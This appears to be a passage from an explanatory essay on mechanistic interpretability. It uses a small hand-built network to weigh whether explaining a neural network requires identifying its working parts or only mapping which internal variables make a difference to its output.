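# Components or causal networks: what an explanation of a neural network's behaviour must contain

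## What it means to explain a neural network's behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what artificial neural networks do by studying the calculations inside them. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the structure of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers used in it, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down how the finished network translates a sentence or adds two numbers, so researchers have to study the network to find its method, if it has one.

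Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can read every number in it and recalculate every output. But this complete account does not help people understand why the network behaves as it does. An explanation therefore has to leave most of it out, and researchers disagree about what it must keep. On one view, an explanation must identify the network's working parts and describe what each of them does. On the other, it only needs to show which internal quantities affect the output, and how.

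### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. While the network processes an input, each unit holds one number, called its activation. The word "activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer holds. The units of the first layer hold the input. To compute the activation of a later unit, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

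Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network of thirteen units with hand-chosen weights, small enough to follow on paper. It takes four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, which form two pairs. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. So (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,0) get a yes, and (0,0,0,1) gets a no. Psychologists use the same puzzle, with shapes or faces in place of numbers, to test whether children and animals can judge a relation between relations.

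The first hidden layer has four units:

$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$, $h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$.

In an ordinary run at most one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is above zero, and their sum is $p = |x_1 - x_2|$, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. In the same way $h_3 + h_4$ gives $q = |x_3 - x_4|$ for the other pair. The second hidden layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit combines these four with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

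$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q))$

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no". There are only four cases.

| $p$ | $q$ | Sum before the last ReLU | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, $y$ would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the answer would be wrong. (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the same two terms in their formula for a larger version of the network.) It doesn't matter that 0.01 is small, because the answer depends only on whether $y$ is above zero.

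### Probes and interventions

This network is easy to understand because it was designed to be. When Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trained a network on the same task, looking at the trained network did not show whether it used the pair-by-pair method. Researchers need other tools to understand trained networks, and the small example can show what those tools do.

A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations. To probe for whether $x_1$ equals $x_2$, the researcher runs all sixteen possible inputs, records $h_1$ and $h_2$, and fits a rule that predicts the property from those two numbers. The rule "equal if $h_1 + h_2$ is below one half" is right every time, so the activations contain the information. But a probe only observes activations, so even a perfect one doesn't show that later units use the property. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*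 (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, classifies probing as correlational. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that can be decoded from a network and information that the network's later steps use.

To find out whether anything depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$, the researcher has to change them. In an intervention, the researcher sets an internal variable to a chosen value, lets the rest of the calculation run as usual, and records how the output changes. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. On the input (1,0,0,0), the network gives $y = 0.01$, which means no. Setting $h_1$ to zero on that run reduces both $p$ and $y$ to 0, and the answer becomes yes. The same ablation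 on (0,1,0,0) changes nothing, because $h_1$ was already zero. Over the sixteen inputs, ablating $h_1$ makes four answers wrong.

Activation patching (also called an interchange intervention) is more delicate than wiping an activation out. The researcher replaces the activation with its value from a run on another input. On the input (0,0,0,0), both pairs match, every hidden unit is 0, and the network answers yes. On (1,0,0,0), $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If the researcher runs (0,0,0,0) again but overwrites $h_1$ and $h_2$ with these values, the four inputs, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are all still 0. But the second hidden layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, the output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and the answer changes to no. The network now answers as it would if the first pair differed, even though the first pair in the input matches.

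Together, the two patched units are a mediator, meaning that they lie on a causal path from the input to the output and carry part of the effect. Mueller and colleagues measure how much a mediator matters by its indirect effect, which is the output on the normal run minus the output on the same input after the intervention. Here that is $0 - 0.01 = -0.01$, which is negative only because of the order of subtraction.

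One patch is weak evidence for a general claim about $h_1$ and $h_2$, so two more are useful. Patching the same two units from a run on (1,1,0,0) leaves the answer on (0,0,0,0) at *yes*. The input (1,1,0,0) also has a 1 in first place, but its first pair matches, so the patch can't just be carrying over the value of $x_1$. The original patch, which sets $h_1$ to 1 and $h_2$ to 0, changes the answer on (0,0,1,0) from *no* to *yes*, because $p$ and $q$ are then both 1. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the second pair matches.

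*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, follows the common practice of describing ablation as a test of whether a part is necessary for a behaviour and patching as a test of whether it is sufficient. In the runs above, $h_1$ is necessary for the no on (1,0,0,0), and putting its value into (0,0,0,0) is sufficient to produce a no there. But the last patch shows that this value is sufficient only while the second pair matches. Claims of necessity and sufficiency always depend on such conditions, even when they are unstated.

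### What the example leaves open

All these manipulations can be described as changes to a causal model. In the definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The network is already such a model, with thirteen variables. An ablation or a patch replaces a variable's function with a constant for one run.

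The same behaviour also has a much smaller causal model, with three variables besides the four inputs: $B_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, $B_2$ is 1 if the second pair matches, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. If $B_1$ corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, and $B_2$ to $h_3$ and $h_4$ together, then matching interventions on the small model and on the network have matching effects. This relation is called causal abstraction.

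Suppose someone asks why the network answers no to (1,0,0,0). One reply is that the answer depends on two internal quantities, one in $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the other in $h_3$ and $h_4$. Switching either one flips the answer, but switching both leaves it unchanged. This reply is true. It predicts the result of every patch that swaps a whole pair of units, and it shows which units to change to get a different answer.

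A different answer describes what each part of the network does. $h_1$ and $h_2$ compare $x_1$ with $x_2$, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ compare $x_3$ with $x_4$. The second hidden layer subtracts each result from the other and also passes both results on. The output unit then weighs the differences against the results, so that its value is positive if and only if exactly one pair fails to match.

The *component requirement* is the claim that an explanation of a network's behaviour must identify the components, what each of them does, and how they are organised. The *causal-network view* is the claim that an explanation is adequate once it includes which internal variables make a difference to the behaviour, and how. The choice between them affects how much of the published work should be judged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work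 into two phases, in which researchers first find a minimal subset of the network that is responsible for a behaviour and then assign an interpretation to each part they found. A study that stops after the first phase has not yet explained anything by the component requirement, though it may already have explained a good deal by the causal-network view.

One could suspect that the two replies differ only in wording, and that a full enough list of effects simply is a description of what the parts do. A second network, built for the purpose, shows where they come apart. Keep the first hidden layer exactly as it was. Replace the second with two units, one holding $p + q$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, and let the output be

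$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.01(p + q) - 0.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1))$.

This network counts the pairs that differ and outputs 0.01 if the count is one. It never computes the difference between $p$ and $q$. Its output still matches the original network's on all sixteen inputs, and under every patch that replaces both $h_1$ and $h_2$ or both $h_3$ and $h_4$. A list of those effects is therefore the same for both networks.

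A defender of the component requirement will take this as support, because the later parts of the two networks do different things and an explanation that fits both misses the difference. A defender of the causal-network view has two replies. First, the small model with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ is true of both networks, and an explanation that covers more cases is usually better. Second, anyone who cares about the second hidden layer can add its units and their effects to the list. The second reply is strong, and the question then becomes whether a long enough list still leaves anything out.

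### Explanation and evidence

The two sides disagree about what an explanation contains, but because they run the same experiments, it is easy to think they disagree about how to test one. The patching result above is evidence for both "$h_1$ and $h_2$ compare the first pair" and "the answer depends on $h_1$ and $h_2$", and each of these is a candidate piece of an explanation.

The component requirement can also be met with ordinary causal evidence. Suppose a researcher has either the comparing network or the counting network but doesn't know which. On the input (1,0,1,0), both pairs differ and both networks answer yes. In the counting network, zeroing the unit that holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ raises $y$ to 0.02 and changes the answer to no. In the comparing network, no single ablation in the second hidden layer changes the answer on that input. The researcher can therefore use ablation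 to find out which operation the later units perform.

Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance (whether changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). They argue that an intervention can establish relevance, but that the same effect is consistent with different accounts of the role. To identify the role, their recommendation is roughly that a researcher state the operation the part supposedly performs and derive from it which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same. The experiment is then entirely causal, although the hypothesis it tests is about what the part does.

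A single run can even count towards claims of quite different content. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper on the statistics of such experiments, distinguishes claims that a simpler model preserves the network's causal behaviour from claims that particular units support a behaviour. For the second sort a usual score is recovery, the share of the difference between two runs that a patch restores:

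$\Delta = \dfrac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$

Here the "clean" run supplies the activations and the "corrupted" run receives them. For the patch from (1,0,0,0) into (0,0,0,0), the recovery is $(0.01 - 0)/(0.01 - 0) = 1$, the maximum. The patched run also counts as one agreement between the network and the small model, because the small model also answers no when $B_1$ is set to 0 on (0,0,0,0). The recovery score doesn't specify what $h_1$ and $h_2$ do with the inputs, but the small model does.

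Definitions in the field do not always separate what an explanation must contain from how it must relate to evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that describes a model's internal variables and the causal pathways through them, holds up on new examples, and can be tested by interventions. The variables and pathways are part of the explanation's content, but testability concerns its relation to evidence, and an explanation in terms of either components or causal networks could be testable. The definition also requires an explanation to identify components or features that fit together into a circuit, which partly meets the component requirement, but it does not require an account of what each component does.

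### The senses of "mechanistic"

The name "mechanistic interpretability" doesn't settle what an explanation must contain, because people use "mechanistic" to mean several different things. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses, two technical and two cultural. In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic. In the narrow cultural sense, the word covers work from one community, which formed largely around concerns about AI safety and at first published mostly on blogs and forums. In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, including that of the older natural language processing community, which had pursued similar aims for years before the label was in use.

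In the remaining sense, the narrow technical one, mechanistic research discovers the causal mechanisms inside a network that explain all or part of how it turns its input into its output. This excludes tests of inputs and outputs alone, as well as studies that describe the structure of activations, or correlate them with something, without intervening. The patching experiment is therefore mechanistic in this sense, while a probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense.

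According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and it first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and which were losing credibility at the time. The term's meaning later became looser because the term was successful, and more and more people wanted to use it.

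Some researchers want an even stricter causal sense, which only a complete causal pathway from input to output would satisfy. Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads, a well-known finding about language models, to show how much this would exclude. Given the text "ABABA", these parts of the model attend to what followed an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". Under the stricter definition, an explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to the prediction. The patch on $h_1$ and $h_2$ doesn't meet this definition either, since on its own it reveals nothing about the second hidden layer.

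Even the strict version uses "mechanism" in the causal modeller's sense, meaning a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. A study can find such a function without describing what any part of the network does. Philosophers of science usually mean something richer, a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adopts their usage and holds that the field ultimately seeks explanations of this sort. If that is right, the component requirement follows from the field's own aim, but it needs a separate argument if "mechanism" has only its causal meaning.

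## Mechanisms: parts, what they do, and how they are organised

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science held that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from laws of nature. This account fitted biology badly, because biologists cite few laws and constantly refer to mechanisms. From the 1990s, a group of philosophers called the "new mechanists" tried to work out what biologists mean by "mechanism". The component requirement is their answer applied to neural networks.

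### Three definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects these philosophers' definitions. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. By this definition, a mechanism must have parts that do something, their arrangement must affect the result, and the whole must work in much the same way each time.

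William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization". An operation is what a part does, so it is close to an activity. Their definition adds the requirement that a mechanism serve a function.

Stuart Glennan and others later dropped the requirements of regularity and function, because some mechanisms work only once or occasionally and some serve no purpose. Their "minimal mechanism" for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Regularity hardly matters for neural networks, since the same weights and input give the same output every time. But researchers often want to explain a network's mistakes, and a mistake has a mechanism even if it serves no purpose, so the minimal definition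 suits them better.

It is also very easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that its terms are abstract and that philosophers can interpret them loosely or strictly. The term "part" causes the most trouble when applied to neural networks.

### A nerve cell

*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) uses a textbook example that has all the elements of a mechanistic explanation. Nerve cells signal to one another with chemicals called neurotransmitters. The phenomenon to be explained is that a cell releases neurotransmitters at the far end of its long fibre (the axon) when neurotransmitters reach its branches (the dendrites), and not otherwise.

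The explanation begins with neurotransmitter molecules binding to channels in the membrane of a dendrite, which opens the channels. Sodium ions flow in and change the voltage across the membrane nearby. Other channels, which respond to voltage, then open and let in more sodium, which opens the next channels, and so on along the cell. When this cascade reaches the end of the axon, calcium channels open there and calcium enters. Small sacs of neurotransmitter then bind to the membrane and release their contents outside the cell.

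The parts are the channels, the membrane, the ions and the sacs. Their activities are binding, opening, flowing in and releasing. Their organisation is where they are and the order in which they act. If the calcium channels were only in the dendrites, calcium would enter far from the sacs, and the cell would presumably release nothing.

What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. Franklin-Hall imagines that the membrane around a channel vibrates slightly whenever a neurotransmitter binds, and that the vibration affects nothing later. The vibration would occur reliably in the cell without being part of the mechanism for release.

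Organisation also distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a pile of sand with a clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of the grains, and swapping two grains doesn't change it, but swapping a clock's parts around stops it from keeping time. The thirteen-unit network is like the clock. Its second hidden layer works with $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Suppose we swap the outgoing connections of $h_2$ and $h_3$, so that $p = h_1 + h_3$ and $q = h_2 + h_4$. Every first-layer unit still does what it did before. But on the input (1,0,1,0), $p$ is now 2 and $q$ is 0, so $y = 2 - 1.98 = 0.02$, and the network's answer is no when it should be yes. It makes the same mistake on (0,1,0,1) and gets the other fourteen inputs right.

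### Woodward's conditions

Machamer and Jim Bogen treat the activities of parts, such as pulling and firing, as basic. Bogen holds that no informative general account separates the activities that produce an effect from the goings-on that don't. Franklin-Hall objects that this leaves the mechanist with little to say to someone who explains neurotransmitter release by the vibration of the membrane, except that competent scientists don't count the vibration as a relevant activity.

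Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, gives a more useful answer. He states conditions that any acceptable model of a mechanism has to meet:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts.
2. For each part, it gives a generalisation about the part's behaviour that stays true under interventions.
3. It is possible, at least in principle, to change the generalisation for one part without changing those for the others.
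4. The model lets people see how the overall output would change if someone changed the input to a part, or the part itself.

The unit $h_1$ meets all of these. Its generalisation is $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which holds whatever values a researcher gives to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researcher can also change the unit itself, for instance by setting its weight on $x_2$ to zero. Then $h_1$ copies $x_1$, while $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ follow the same rules as before. The researcher can predict that a first pair of (1,1) will now count as a mismatch, so the network will give the wrong answer on the four inputs that begin with 1,1 and the right answer on the other twelve.

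Changing one unit at a time is usually easy in a neural network, because each unit has its own weights. Convolutional networks, which are used for images, are an exception because units that process different positions in the image share their weights. To change only one of these units, a researcher has to give it separate weights first.

These conditions state the component requirement in causal terms. A part's activity is the rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and every condition concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. A defender of the causal-network view can accept nearly all of this, because a causal model already has a function for each variable, and an intervention replaces one function while leaving the others unchanged. Woodward adds only that the functions should describe the behaviour of parts.

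### The argument for the component requirement

The reasoning behind the requirement is roughly this:

1. Naming the causes of a behaviour does not show how they produce it.
2. Showing how they produce it requires a description of the parts involved and what they do.
3. An explanation of a network's behaviour has to show how the network produces it.
4. So an explanation of a network's behaviour has to describe parts and what they do.

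Premise 1 is hard to deny. "Neurotransmitters at the dendrites cause release at the end of the axon" is a true causal claim, and anyone who wants to make the cell release neurotransmitters can use it. But it only restates what the biologist wanted explained. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point about gases. The ideal gas law describes how gases expand when heated, so it can't explain why they do. Asking for a mechanism means asking for some of the details between the cause and the effect.

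Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because one can fill in those details with further causes. The inputs affect $h_1$ and $h_2$, these affect the second hidden layer, and the second hidden layer affects the output. This chain has no missing links, even though it leaves out what each unit does. The mechanist can reply that the same chain is true of both the comparing network and the counting network. To tell them apart, a researcher has to add the function at each step, which means describing what each unit does, in Woodward's sense of doing. So premise 2 seems true, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a causal network with a function written at every arrow already satisfies it, provided its variables stand for parts.

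Premise 3 looks the weakest. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a network may want to know what change to the application would have led to approval, and the answer needn't mention the inside of the network. The mechanist can reply that this explains one decision, whereas the requirement is about how a network handles a range of inputs. That reply is fair, but it limits the requirement to explanations of how the network works, which not everyone who asks "why?" is looking for.

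### Mechanists on AI

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the requirement to AI systems. They want researchers to describe a trained system as the organised activities of its functionally relevant components, and they recommend using the discovery strategies of the life sciences to do this. They use "component" for any unit or structure that serves a specific function in the system, whether a single neuron, a circuit, or a pattern spread over many neurons.

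Kästner and Crook criticise explanation methods such as LIME and counterfactual explanations because they don't show how the inside of a system turns inputs into outputs, or predict what it will do in a new situation. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour to show which input features mattered most for a given classification. A counterfactual explanation specifies a change to the input that would have changed the decision, as in the loan case. Kästner and Crook think that both are useful in the right setting.

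They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP can classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. The example supports Kästner and Crook, although the explanation is quite thin by their own standard, because it identifies one kind of component and what it responds to but covers almost none of how the rest is organised.

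Researchers writing in the journal *Distill* studied how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. They traced the connections back from the curve-detecting neurons to the input and found that early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine the lines into curves. This mechanism involves about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

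Kästner and Crook regard this rebuilding as a severe test, one that a false account would very probably have failed. It shows that the described method can detect curves. On its own, it would not show that InceptionV1 uses that method, because two networks can respond alike but work differently, as the comparing and counting networks do. The traced connections link the account to InceptionV1 in particular.

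Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends a similar programme. His candidates for components are neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns. Researchers find their roles by decomposition (breaking the system into parts or its task into steps), localisation (matching steps to parts) and recomposition. An earlier version with the same title (2024) states that localisation commits a researcher to the claim that something in the system performs each step. A flowchart that would solve the matching-pairs puzzle therefore becomes part of a mechanistic explanation only when the researcher can show that $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry out the step "compare the first pair".

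Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make something like this requirement part of the field's definition. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are about the network itself rather than a larger product built around it, refer to real entities, are falsifiable, and are "causal-mechanistic". A causal-mechanistic explanation describes the relevant components, how they are organised and how they interact, in a causal chain without unexplained gaps.

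Two of their examples show what the last property excludes. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but contains no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a general law but describes no process. They prefer the explanation that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod.

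But their preferred explanation also has a gap, because it doesn't explain why stronger vibration should push the atoms further apart. Nearly any explanation will have a gap of this kind, so "without gaps" can only mean without gaps at a chosen level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to accept this, since they endorse a remark by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

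### The weight file

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers understand each individual part of a neural network but do not understand the network. Yet the low-level facts that researchers already have about any network seem to meet the component requirement in full, because the weights and the architecture specification together list every part, every operation and the whole organisation.

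The file even passes Woodward's test, or comes very close. It describes an organised set of units. Each unit's formula holds under interventions, and a researcher can alter one formula without changing the rest, then run the network again to find out how the change affects the output. But Woodward offers his conditions as necessary ones, so a model can meet them all and still be a bad explanation. This is a better response than objecting that running the network shows *what* the output would be without letting anyone "see how" it comes about, because that objection depends heavily on two words.

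Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition doesn't exclude the file either. The file concerns the network itself, refers to real numbers stored in a real machine, and contains no gaps. They also propose measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how closely the activations it predicts match the network's own at every layer. The file gets a perfect score because it specifies the network exactly. Their definition determines which explanations count as mechanistic, and they leave the question of which ones are good to later work.

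The file falls short as an explanation partly because it is too long. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to keep in mind. For a network with thirteen units, the file is nearly an explanation, since a patient reader can work out the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason, but they add that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original, so being short is not enough.

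The bigger problem is that the file lists the wrong parts. Nearly every unit in the file does the same simple arithmetic. In the small network, neither hidden unit can compare the first pair alone, because $h_1$ stays at zero for both (0,0) and (0,1), and $h_2$ stays at zero for (1,0). The two units perform this activity together, so it appears only in a description that treats them as one part. In larger networks the useful parts are harder to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that these parts are generally neither neurons nor weights, and that researchers have to propose them and then look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

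The weight file is an equal problem for the causal-network view, because it is also a complete causal model of the network. Neither view can accept a full list as an explanation. The component requirement must therefore be that an explanation identifies the *right* parts, and someone has to say which parts those are.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have no rule for how to divide a system into parts. A model could divide the nerve cell into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the fourth releases neurotransmitters. This model is true, and its parts affect one another in a definite order that leads from the input to the output, but it fails as an explanation. A model that describes every atom in the cell fails for a different reason, which is that it is far too detailed.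 A neural network's weight file is the counterpart of this atomic model.

Craver has suggested several marks of a genuine component, and Franklin-Hall tests quarter-cells against them. Scientists should be able to detect a component with several independent methods, and they can measure a quarter-cell's properties with the same instruments they use for a channel. They should also be able to change other things by manipulating the component, and it should exist in normal conditions, not only in contrived ones. Quarter-cells meet these criteria too.

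A component should also have a stable set of properties. This requirement looks more promising, but Franklin-Hall finds it hard to say how stable the properties must be. If some stability is enough, quarter-cells qualify. If mechanists insist on the most stable parts available, their components will be those of fundamental physics, because even proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall also considers an intermediate standard, which requires a part's relevant properties to last as long as the whole cell's behaviour does. Quarter-cells meet this standard too, since each quarter must still pass the signal on in any conditions where the cell works. They also pass Craver's more elaborate test, which requires that changes to the part affect the whole and vice versa.

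Mechanists could accept whatever parts scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. That definition may pick out the right groups, but it doesn't explain what makes them right.

A related difficulty is deciding where to stop. Mechanists think that taking a system apart explains more than leaving it whole. That seems to imply that taking the parts apart would explain still more, all the way down to the atoms. If it would, the weight file should be the best possible explanation of a network.

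Bad divisions are as easy to make in networks as in cells. We could group $h_1$ with $h_3$, and $h_2$ with $h_4$. The first group would detect (1,0) pairs, and the second would detect (0,1) pairs. Both descriptions are true, both groups are stable, and a researcher can change the answer by manipulating either group. Nothing on Craver's list gives a reason to choose the original grouping over this crossed one.

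### How to choose the parts

One reply uses Herbert Simon's 1969 idea of near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable if it divides into groups whose members interact strongly with one another and only weakly with the rest. This favours the original grouping. Eight connections with non-zero weights run from the inputs to the first hidden layer. If $x_1$, $x_2$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ form one group and $x_3$, $x_4$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ the other, all eight stay within a group. If $x_1$, $x_3$, $h_1$ and $h_3$ form one group and the remaining four the other, four of the eight run between groups. The idea also counts against treating quarter-cells as parts. A channel's atoms are bound much more tightly to one another than to their surroundings, whereas a cut a quarter of the way along a cell is no more natural than a cut anywhere else.

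But near-decomposability doesn't settle how fine the parts should be, because atoms, proteins and cells are all nearly decomposable. And in many trained networks almost every unit in a layer connects to almost every unit in the next, so clean boundaries may not exist. Kästner and Crook answer that decomposability comes in degrees, and that researchers can only find out how decomposable a given network is by trying to decompose it. They add that researchers can learn something useful without going down to individual parameters.

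A mechanist can also appeal to the phenomenon, since a mechanism contains only what is relevant to it. This excludes the vibrating membrane but not the quarter-cells, because each quarter matters to the release. The quarter-cell model does worse, however, when the phenomenon includes more than the link between input and output. For instance, the textbook model implies that a cell with no calcium outside it will release nothing, because no calcium can enter at the end of the axon. The quarter-cell model does not imply this. Its defender could add that calcium enters the last quarter and sodium enters the first, but the model would then include channels, and the division into quarters would add nothing to the explanation.

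*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* suggests, more radically, that researchers should stop assuming that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single activity in one study and break it down into the opening and closing of channels in another, and neither level is the real one. The paper says researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

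A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a network's activations down into a set of learned features. The number of features it produces, and how fine or coarse they are, depends on the experimenter's settings. If there is no single true set of features, some of this variation is to be expected, though researchers often take it as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet.

This suggestion is a better reply to Franklin-Hall than deferring to scientists, because anyone can check whether one decomposition predicts more than another. But it means two studies could list different components for the same behaviour and both meet the component requirement. Even the crossed grouping has a use. An engineer who wanted the network to miss every (0,1) pair but still detect every (1,0) pair would have to switch off $h_2$ and $h_4$, so those two units are the right part for that purpose.

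## Causal networks: explaining by what would change

The engineer who switches off $h_2$ and $h_4$ needs to know only what will happen when she does. The causal-network view treats this kind of knowledge as the pattern for explanation in general. Its main philosophical source is interventionism, the theory of causation and explanation that Woodward set out in a 2003 book and has defended since.

### Causes as difference-makers

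Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, gives the theory's core definition. A variable $X$ is causally relevant to a variable $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change the value of $Y$ or the probabilities of its values.

The word "some" makes this definition easy to satisfy. Ablating $h_1$ changes only four of the network's sixteen answers, but a single change would make $h_1$ a cause of the answer. Woodward admits that the definition is uninformative in this respect. People usually want to know which changes in $X$ lead to which changes in $Y$, and in what circumstances. An equation can provide this information if it holds when someone sets $X$, not only when someone observes it.

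*Mechanistic Explanation* (Woodward, 2013) describes an intervention on $X$ as an idealised manipulation that affects $Y$, if at all, only through the change in $X$. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and coughing, so the two tend to occur together. Dyeing people's fingers yellow would be an intervention on finger colour, and it wouldn't make them cough. Getting them to smoke more would also turn their fingers yellow, but it isn't an intervention on finger colour, because smoking also causes coughing by another route. In a brain or a society it is hard to change one thing without disturbing others. In a neural network, a researcher can do so by overwriting a single activation, which comes close to the ideal.

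On this theory, explaining something means giving information that answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". An explanation of why the network answered "no" to (1,0,0,0) should let people work out what it would have answered if the first pair had matched, or if $h_1$ had taken a different value.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Often a cause works partly through a mediator and partly by other routes, and interventions can separate the two. In an invented example, an input $X$, a mediator $M$ and an output $Y$ follow the rule $Y = 3X + 7M$, with $M$ equal to $X$ in ordinary runs. Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 and letting $M$ respond raises $Y$ by 10, which is the *total effect*. Leaving $X$ at 0 but setting $M$ to 1, the value it would have if $X$ were 1, raises $Y$ by 7, which is the *indirect effect* through $M$. Setting $X$ to 1 but holding $M$ at 0 raises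 $Y$ by 3, which is the *direct effect*. In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

Subtracting 7 from 10 can replace the last experiment for this rule, but not in general. The thirteen-unit network is a counterexample. When its input changes from (0,0,0,0) to (1,0,1,0), the output $y$ stays at 0, so the total effect is 0. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ together as the mediator, patching them alone raises $y$ to 0.01. Changing the input while holding $h_1$ and $h_2$ at 0 also raises $y$ to 0.01, through $h_3$. This second effect is "direct" only in the sense that it bypasses the chosen mediator. The indirect and direct effects therefore sum to 0.02, although the total effect is 0. A researcher who measured only the total effect would conclude that the change of input doesn't matter, even though either half of it alone would flip the answer.

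### What the arrows leave out

Researchers draw causal networks as variables joined by arrows. Woodward's example in the 2013 paper is a map of the genes that control early development in the sea urchin. Eric Davidson and colleagues made the map by disrupting genes and recording which others changed. An arrow from one gene to another means that some change in the first leads to a change in the second. The arrow doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether the second gene also depends on a third. Equations can add these details, for instance that gene $Z$ is active only if $X$ and $Y$ both are.

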